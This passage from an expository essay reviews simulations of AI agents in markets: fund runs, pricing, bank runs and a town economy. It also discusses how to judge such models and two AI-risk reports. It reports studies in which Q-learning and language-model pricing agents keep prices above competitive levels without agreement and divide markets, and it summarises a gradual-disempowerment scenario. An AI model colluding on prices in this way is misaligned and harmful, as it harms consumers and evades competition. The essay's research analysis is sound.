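The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, all with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero. Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasoning each copy wrote before deciding. When θ was 0.55, some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected caution, thought the rest were equally likely to stay or redeem, or wanted to guard against the worst case. The game gave no reason to prefer one of these arguments, so tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to lead copies to different ones.

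Giving the copies private, less precise estimates of θ solved this problem and made them more predictable. All the copies then reasoned, as in the theory, that the others would redeem below some threshold.

However, the experiment changed the agents' information as well as their decision engine. The language models received a description of the payoffs but never experienced a default, whereas the Q-learners learned only from their own outcomes. A language model that kept a record of its past losses might also redeem too often. Anand and colleagues suggest studying such combinations, and markets where both kinds of investor trade.

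The prompt's wording also had some influence. Fewer copies redeemed in the middle range when the prompt described an abstract game and didn't mention a fund. The researchers suspect that financial language makes the model more cautious.

### Do pricing algorithms collude?

Economists have argued for longer about algorithms that set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that used Q-learning to compete repeatedly on price. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They sustained the high prices by punishing price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returning to cooperation.

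In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand and colleagues (2026) contrast this "win-win" for the sellers with the "lose-lose" outcome of their fund. Q-learners coordinated in both cases, on high profits for the sellers and on a harmful run on the fund. A regulator who knows that an algorithm coordinates well therefore can't infer which outcome it will coordinate on.

Critics doubt that the pricing result would carry over to real firms. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. In the published version, they object that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective, and that the competitors are all committed to the same algorithm. A firm that could switch algorithms, or that needed profits this year, might never learn to collude.

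The result also depends on how many prices the sellers can choose from. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* has sellers take turns changing their prices. They settled on collusion when they had few prices to choose from, but as the number grew they increasingly moved through price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced much of the effect to how the algorithm updates its estimates. When sellers ignore future profits and update only the estimate for the price they charged, prices can end up near a monopolist's, but prices become competitive if the sellers also work out what every other price would have earned. As with the hot stove effect, an algorithm can keep a wrong estimate of an action because it has stopped trying that action. The same change to the learning rule might prevent both failures, even though they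 look very different.

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on them quickly reach high prices without being told to collude. Concern about starting a price war was one cause. Harmless-looking phrases in the prompt substantially changed how high the prices went. Competition can also fail when agents compete on quantity. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents divided the markets for several goods between them.

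*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when all sellers used the same model and valued future profits, prices were 22% above the competitive level with DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it with GPT-5-mini. Sellers that cared only about current profits charged less than the competitive level. GPT-5-mini sellers whose prompt told them to avoid collusion also charged less than that level, and their prices fell almost to cost.

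High prices without an agreement therefore persist when the decision engine changes, at least in simulated markets, but the size of the effect and the remedy depend on the engine. A plain-language instruction works on some language models but has no effect on a Q-learner, whose designer would have to change what it learns from. The objection about shared algorithms is also still relevant, because in the best-documented cases all the sellers use the same algorithm.

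### The same persona in a different layout

A change of engine can be much smaller than a switch from Q-learning to a language model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of a prompt. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect.

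The prompt gave each player the persona of a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, players cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a list than when it was prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing DeepSeek alone would have suggested that layout hardly matters.

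A follow-up from October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), shows that interaction can magnify the effect of layout. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, changing the layout cut cooperation from 98% to 23%. Against four simple programs, such as one that always defects, the same change shifted cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two language models can respond to each other's defections, so a slight difference at the start can grow. DeepSeek's reaction to the layout, however, was about 9 points smaller when it played itself than when it played the programs. A modeller therefore can't test one agent alone and assume that the population will be equally sensitive.

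Ye and colleagues propose that researchers test their simulations more thoroughly the more they want to claim.

| Claim | What it asserts | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Something might happen | More than one prompt, seed and AI model |
| Mechanism | Why it happens | Also how agents are described, what they remember, how they interact and how the researchers measure the outcome |
| Policy | What an intervention would do | The most extensive tests, because readers may take the result for a prediction |

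Like Galán and colleagues, they separate assumptions that belong to the phenomenon, such as who knows whom in a social network, from incidental ones, such as the layout of a persona. On their scale of claims, Anand and colleagues' finding about language-model investors is still exploratory because it comes from one language model, though with three prompts.

These tests need to be repeated. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents discussing AI regulation on a social network. In the first study, GPT-5.2 agents formed tighter groups when they saw more posts, while how often they were active had no clear effect. In the October study, the result was the other way round. The researchers may have changed other settings between the studies, but the disagreement suggests that one audit is not enough to show that an assumption is harmless.

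### A bank run with the rule in the prompt

Sometimes a new engine produces the same result. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulated the crisis of March 2023 with three banks of 50 depositors each: Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. In every round, a language model read a description of one depositor, the bank's condition, the latest withdrawals and posts from the depositor's contacts. It then decided whether to withdraw and could write a post.

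Panic could reach First Republic through depositors with accounts at both banks, through social networks among each bank's depositors, and through a general spread of bad news. The researchers switched these channels on and off in sets of 20 runs.

| Active channels | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Bad news only | 5% |
| Social networks only | 5% |
| Shared depositors only | 20% |
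| Shared depositors and social networks | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

Rajan and Ruaño then replaced the language model with a formula that combined the bank's condition, the contacts' posts and recent withdrawals. The banks failed in the same order, and First Republic still became likely to fail once the strength of the news channel passed about 0.10. Withdrawals were slightly lower. The researchers concluded that the result comes from the structure of the agent-based model.

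That is probably right, but the swap was a weak test. The published prompt states that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if the risk of default is high or rising, if contacts are worried, or if many people withdrew in the last round. The formula uses the same three factors, so the language model was largely following a similar rule written in words. A stronger test would describe the situation and leave out the advice. Rajan and Ruaño did something like this when they gave the model a laboratory game about bank runs. Its choices shifted in the same direction as people's when banks became more fragile, but were less varied.

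The order of failures is also weak evidence, because the researchers scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline and let only a fifth as much bad news reach the regional bank. The detailed results for language-model depositors come from a single random seed.

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* reports a similar agreement in Schelling's segregation model. Using a language model to count one agent's neighbours left the dynamics unchanged and made the simulation much slower. But that agent was one of about 320, and its rule for moving stayed the same, so the swap had little chance of changing the dynamics and the agreement is weak evidence that the result survives a change of engine.

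### A tourist boom that stopped at the till

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, gave their agents much more freedom. They put 100 language-model agents in a simulated town based on the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents could work shifts, shop, talk and remember, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The simulation accounted for every rupee, so the researchers could trace where money went.

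They compared two-week runs with few tourists and runs with 12 times as many arrivals.

| Outcome | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses making sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

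Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and the owners kept the difference. Twenty agents who received 5,000 rupees each also saved most of it, with 97% left after 13 days. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3–4% of the grant, compared with 20–50% for human households. Part of that gap may be due to the short run, since studies of people often cover about three months.

A rule-based model of the town would have produced inflation and a wider boom because its modeller would have written in the links that failed here. If the town's businesses reversed Axtell and Farmer's price-cutting rule and raised prices by 5% after each busy day, prices would almost double in two weeks of busy days. The modeller would also write a rule for spending. If everyone who received money spent half of it, a grant of 5,000 rupees would eventually lead to another 5,000 rupees of purchases. At 4%,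 it leads to about 200 rupees.

The language-model town has hidden assumptions too. Agents changed a price about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. The researchers acknowledge that prices are sticky partly because they set the menus at the start. Real restaurants also rarely change their menus within two weeks, so the simulated prices may be less strange than they look. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but have not tried it. In pricing experiments, where the agent's only job is to set a price, language models do so readily. A real shop that used an AI agent to manage prices would presumably instruct it to set them.

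The choice of language model mattered more than the agents' memory. Removing memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though only six matched pairs of runs tested this. Replacing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and increased movement between wealth groups by 62%. Some of that difference may come from failed tool use rather than economic judgement, because gpt-oss-20b's attempts to use the town's economic tools failed more than twice as often. The main finding, how wages and prices respond to tourists, was not part of the comparison and so has not been tested with a different model.

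The results also depended on the length of the run. After two weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the start and the end. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and to 0.75 in the only run that lasted 26. A two-week simulation would have suggested that the rich stay rich, and it may also be too short to show whether owners eventually share a boom with their workers.

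## Do these models forecast failure or only prove it possible?

Most simulations of AI economies so far have proved that collective failures are possible but have not forecast them. A forecast would also require estimating how likely a failure is, and the evidence for that is mostly missing. Still, proving that a failure is possible can refute a claim that a system is safe, and regulators can prepare for some failures without knowing how likely they are.

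### What one run proves

A run shows only that its assumptions are sufficient to produce an outcome. The table separates four claims about the stop-loss market, in which ten agents have loss limits from 1% to 10% and each sale lowers the price by *k*%.

| Claim | Example | Does a run support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions are sufficient | With *k* = 1, a 1% shock makes all ten agents sell | Yes |
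| They are necessary | All ten sell only if they have these limits | No, and it is false, because a shared signal could also make them all sell |
| They are true | Real trading agents have such limits | No, someone has to test the agents |
| The outcome is likely | Such a sell-off will happen within ten years | No, this also depends on how common such shocks and markets are |

Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, describes every run as a strict deduction, even if the model includes random events. But runs alone cannot establish which conditions are necessary for an outcome. Marks suggests that economists favour models they can solve with algebra partly because these can yield necessary conditions as well as sufficient ones. In the stop-loss market, algebra shows that with these ten limits, a 1% shock causes a complete sell-off if and only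 if *k* is at least 1. A thousand runs with different values of *k* would provide evidence for this but not prove it.

When a hand-written rule causes a simulated crash, readers can inspect every premise. The deduction is harder to use when a language model makes the decisions, because the premises then include billions of numbers inside its network.

### Does generating a pattern explain it?

Epstein's best-known claim is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." In his view, an explanation of a pattern has to show plausible agents producing it. Economists often explain a pattern by proving it is an equilibrium, but Epstein objects that this doesn't show how people could have reached it or how long that would take.

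Under the motto, growing a pattern is necessary to explain it, but not sufficient. For example, the simulated farmers of the Artificial Anasazi model might settle in the right places by wandering blindly, but that would not explain why the real farmers lived there.

In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies*, the philosopher Grüne-Yanoff argues that models like this one offer at most a potential explanation. A simulated car crash can explain why a windscreen broke, because engineers have measured the car's materials and the laws of mechanics are well confirmed. No comparable evidence supports the farmers' rules. The model also applies the same rules while settlers colonise an empty valley and while the population grows, stagnates and collapses. A rule that experiments confirmed in one of these situations might fail in another. Researchers could test the rule in all of them, but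 Grüne-Yanoff argues that those experiments would already reveal everything of interest, making the simulation unnecessary.

This last argument is weaker for AI agents that interact only through a price. In the stop-loss market, an experimenter could test each of the ten agents at ten different losses, for a total of 100 tests. The agents' stop-loss limits can combine in ten billion ways, and a simulation can calculate the result of any combination. The argument is stronger if agents also react to one another's messages, because nobody can test every message they might receive.

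Grüne-Yanoff's standard may also be too strict. Social scientists rarely know all the rules people follow, so the standard would rule out most causal explanations of social events. Risky mortgage lending surely helps explain the 2008 crisis, even though nobody has a complete account of how everyone involved behaved.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is a problem that many models with different rules can produce the same pattern. Grüne-Yanoff calls this abundance "an embarrassment", because two or three candidates would bring researchers close to an explanation, but thousands leave nearly all the work undone. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein calls it an embarrassment of riches, and points out that hurricane forecasters combine several models with different mechanisms into a cone of possible paths. However, forecasters can compare their models with new hurricanes every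 year and learn which ones to trust, while no such record exists for collapses caused by AI agents.

Grüne-Yanoff does accept that an untested simulation can reveal a role that something in the real system must play. One early climate model became unstable after about four simulated weeks, and the researchers steadied it partly by falsely assuming that air loses no energy to friction. The model therefore showed that something must steady the real atmosphere, but it could not explain what. Market models can be useful in the same way. Stop-loss limits, margin calls and volatility targets all turn a fall in prices into more selling. A regulator can look for whatever has that effect among AI agents, even if no existing model has the right rule.

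Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) argue in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* that a model should not be used to test interventions if it reproduces a pattern without a plausible mechanism. They borrow the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers correctly but not in the way most people do, so they would not help explain why a pupil makes mistakes. They also found that early studies with language models often treated evidence about individual agents, such as how believable they seemed, as evidence about the whole population.

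### One model, several purposes

How good a model is depends on its purpose. Simulation researchers distinguish at least seven purposes, each with its own standard.

| Purpose | What the modeller has to provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Repeated accurate results for data that nobody had seen | The Oxford lockdown forecast, so far a single success |
| Explanation | A plausible mechanism whose results fit the data | Artificial Anasazi |
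| Description | A careful record of one particular case | Hungary's housing model |
| Theoretical exposition | A general account of how a set of assumptions behaves | The map of Mark 0's regimes |
| Illustration | One clear case | Schelling's counters |
| Analogy | A useful way to think about something else | Granovetter's rioters as a picture of traders |
| Social learning | A view of a problem that a group can share | A land-use model that herders and foresters build together |

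A model may meet one standard, such as prediction, and fail another, such as explanation. The gas laws predicted how gases behave long before anyone could explain why, and Darwin could explain how species arise without predicting which ones would. In 1972 a group working for the Club of Rome published a model of the world economy in which delayed feedback caused the population to collapse. The group wrote that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers treated them as forecasts and criticised them for being wrong.

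The word "predict" adds to the confusion because modellers also use it for anything a program calculates. A modeller who predicts that AI advisers will deepen a crash may mean only that simulated advisers did. Most market models of AI agents are illustrations or theoretical expositions. Kohli's model is an exposition because it explores how one set of assumptions behaves in 240 economies, but readers can easily mistake its losses in basis points for forecasts.

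### What a proof of possibility can refute

A stop-loss limit is prudent for each agent because it is meant to cap that agent's loss. Yet with *k* = 1, ten such limits turn a 1% shock into an 11% loss. This one case is enough to refute the claim that every market of prudent agents is safe, which many people would expect to be true.

A counterexample needs much less realism than a forecast, which requires roughly correct values for the number of agents, their limits and *k*. It only has to be consistent and meet the conditions of the claim it refutes. Evenly spaced limits are unrealistic, but the claim covers them. Someone could narrow the claim to markets with irregular limits, but random limits still lead to a complete sell-off in 23.6% of cases. Narrowing it further, to markets where sales barely move the price, would make it more useful, because a regulator can measure that effect.

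The stop-loss market also shows that regulators cannot make a market safe by approving its agents one at a time. The ten agents are identical whether *k* is 0.9 or 1, so no test of individual agents can distinguish the safe market from the dangerous one.

Weaker claims could still be true despite the counterexample. For example, prudent rules might make most markets safer, but finding out would require knowing how common the dangerous markets are.

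### When the possibility is too cheap

A proof of possibility is of little use if the modeller could have produced almost any outcome. With *k* = 1 and a 1% shock, a modeller who can give each agent any whole-number limit from 1% to 10% can produce any number of sales from zero to ten, except nine. To get three sales, the modeller gives three agents limits of 1%, 2% and 3%, and the rest 10%. Nine sales are impossible because they would bring the loss to 10%, the highest limit allowed, so the tenth agent would sell too.

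Showing that five agents might sell is therefore almost uninformative, while showing that exactly nine cannot is more useful. Even that result fails if the modeller can also choose *k*. With *k* = 0.9, nine sales bring the loss to only 9.1%, so an agent with a 10% limit does not sell.

Prompts give modellers even more freedom. Simulated depositors whose prompt tells them to withdraw when others do will probably cause a bank run. A failure is more informative if the modeller took the rules from independent evidence before running the model, or if a respected theory had ruled the failure out. In Anand and colleagues' simulated fund, for example, Q-learning investors kept redeeming even when staying was in theory better whatever the others did.

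### What a probability would need

The figures for random limits, 23.6% if *k* = 1 and 3.9% if *k* = 0.9, are shares of possible markets. They are probabilities for a real market only if its limits vary in this way.

An analyst may also suspect that the agents follow one shared signal, which makes all ten sell at a 1% loss. Let *q* be the probability of a shared signal and *p* the probability that *k* is 1 rather than 0.9. The probability of a complete sell-off after a 1% shock is then

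*q* + (1 − *q*) · [0.236*p* + 0.039(1 − *p*)]

| Probability of a shared signal | *k* = 1 is 10% likely | *k* = 1 is 50% likely | *k* = 1 is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 14% | 22% |
| 10% | 15% | 22% | 29% |
| 50% | 53% | 57% | 61% |

The same simulations are compatible with any answer from 6% to 61%. Most of that range comes from *q*, and running more simulations would not help to estimate *q*.

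Rare events are even harder to forecast. Bouchaud, in *To make sense of complex systems, send in the agents*, warns that their probability can be exponentially sensitive to a model's parameters, and so unknowable in practice. If a crash happens only when 100 independent agents all sell, raising each agent's chance of selling from 50% to 60% makes the crash about 83 million times as likely.

Evidence on how AI agents trade is weak even for ordinary days, let alone in a crash. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading agents based on language models. Only 47 reported including transaction costs, and only 50 reported splitting their data by date, which helps avoid testing agents on periods they have already learned from. Replaying past prices also leaves out the effect of the agent's own sales, which matters most in a crash. A better test would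 put many agents into the same falling market and let their orders move the price.

People may act on a forecast and so change the outcome. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the classic example of customers who believe that a sound bank will fail, withdraw their money and make it fail. A warning can also prevent what it describes. Suppose the risk of a crash is 20% if nobody acts, and a public warning of 20% leads regulators to impose limits that cut the risk to 1%. The warning is then too high, but if the forecaster announces 1% instead, nobody acts and the risk stays at 20%.

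The forecaster can correctly state both risks, 20% without the limits and 1% with them, but neither number on its own is a correct forecast once it is public. To know which will apply, the forecaster would also need a model of how regulators, developers and the AI agents respond to warnings.

### Two arguments about AI risk

Two influential reports from 2025 argue that populations of AI agents could cause serious harm even if each agent seems acceptable on its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible failures into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should compete. It also lists seven factors that can contribute to these failures, such as private information, feedback loops and networks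 in which a small change has large effects.

Hammond and colleagues classify risks without estimating their probability. They point out that developers test AI systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact, and say that new methods are needed to find out how likely and how severe the failures are. They recommend open-ended simulations and studies of how well these match real deployments. Simulations can already supply examples of the risks, such as pricing algorithms that keep prices high. Comparing simulations with real deployments matters more for estimating probabilities, and that work has hardly begun.

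*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers and taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes further replacement easier. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose influence over what happens to them, without any sudden takeover by AI.

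Jedlička objects that this scenario and a similar one describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the social mechanisms that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new laws. People might react to the mere expectation of very powerful AI strongly enough to change how it develops, a turning point Jedlička calls a "social singularity". Countries with different institutions would also follow different paths.

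A model could make this disagreement more precise. Epstein has argued that people cannot avoid using models and can only choose whether to make them explicit, a remark quoted by Pescarmona, Terna and colleagues (2021), in *An Agent-Based Model of COVID-19 Diffusion to Plan and Evaluate Intervention Policies*. Even a very simple model helps here. Suppose AI costs people 10 points of influence over the economy. Each point they lose in the economy costs them *a* points in politics, and each point they lose in politics costs them another *a* points in the economy. If people win back a share *r* of every loss before it spreads, their total loss in the economy is

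10(1 − *r*) / (1 − *a*²(1 − *r*)²)

as long as *a*(1 − *r*) is below 1. Otherwise the losses keep growing.

| Spread between economy and politics (*a*) | Total loss without resistance | Total loss if people win back a third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.9 | 53 points | 10 points |
| 1.2 | Keeps growing | 19 points |
| 1.6 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The calculation shows that both outcomes are possible, and the dispute is largely about the values of *a* and *r*. Jedlička expects substantial resistance, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to weaken, because workers whom AI can replace have less power to strike and a state that taxes AI profits depends less on its citizens. If *a* is 1.2, the decline stays contained only while people win back more than a sixth of every loss. A society could seem to be coping for years before it crossed that threshold.

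The historical evidence is inconclusive. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, as evidence that people resist disruptive technology, but acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The possibility of resistance means that disempowerment isn't inevitable, but showing that it is unlikely would take the same kind of evidence as showing that it is likely. Jedlička says that the paper widens the range of possible futures and is not a complete predictive model.

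An agent-based model could replace the single number *r* with workers, companies and governments that decide whether to organise, and with competing countries. But the modeller would have to choose rules for all of them, and could produce almost any future by varying those rules. The model would be more informative if its rules first had to reproduce the course of past conflicts over new technology.

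### Planning without a probability

Bouchaud takes a middle position between forecasting a failure and merely proving it possible, proposing that agent-based models be used as "all-purpose scenario generators". Their numbers should not be taken at face value, but the models can reveal feedback loops and crises that nobody had imagined. Some events that seem impossible to foresee may turn out to be common in a whole class of models.

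In a stress test, modellers take such a scenario as given and test whether the system would survive it, so they don't have to estimate how likely the scenario is. They can also compare policies within a scenario, as Pescarmona and colleagues did when they simulated a wave of Covid-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont with control measures starting 20 days earlier.

Scenarios can guide a decision even when nobody knows which rules the agents follow. In the stop-loss market, slightly raising one agent's limit helps only if the agents have separate limits, and splitting the agents between two different AI models helps only if they follow a shared signal. If a regulator takes both measures, the larger of the two possible losses after a 1% shock falls from 11% to 6%.

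This approach depends on having a good list of scenarios. Bouchaud wants models to cover all plausible ones, but a simulation can produce only what its rules allow, and modellers choose which rules to try. A regulator who prepares only for sell-offs caused by risk rules may be unprepared for one caused by false information. Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are, as those from the Club of Rome's model did.

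Deciding whether to adopt an expensive safeguard still requires a rough estimate of the probability of a sell-off. If a complete sell-off costs 100 and a safeguard reliably prevents it, the safeguard is worthwhile when it costs less per shock than 100 times that probability. A safeguard costing 3 would be worthwhile under every assumption in the earlier table, where the lowest probability is 6%, but one costing 40 would be worthwhile only in the bottom row, where a shared signal is 50% likely. Before paying that much, a regulator should find out whether the agents share a signal.
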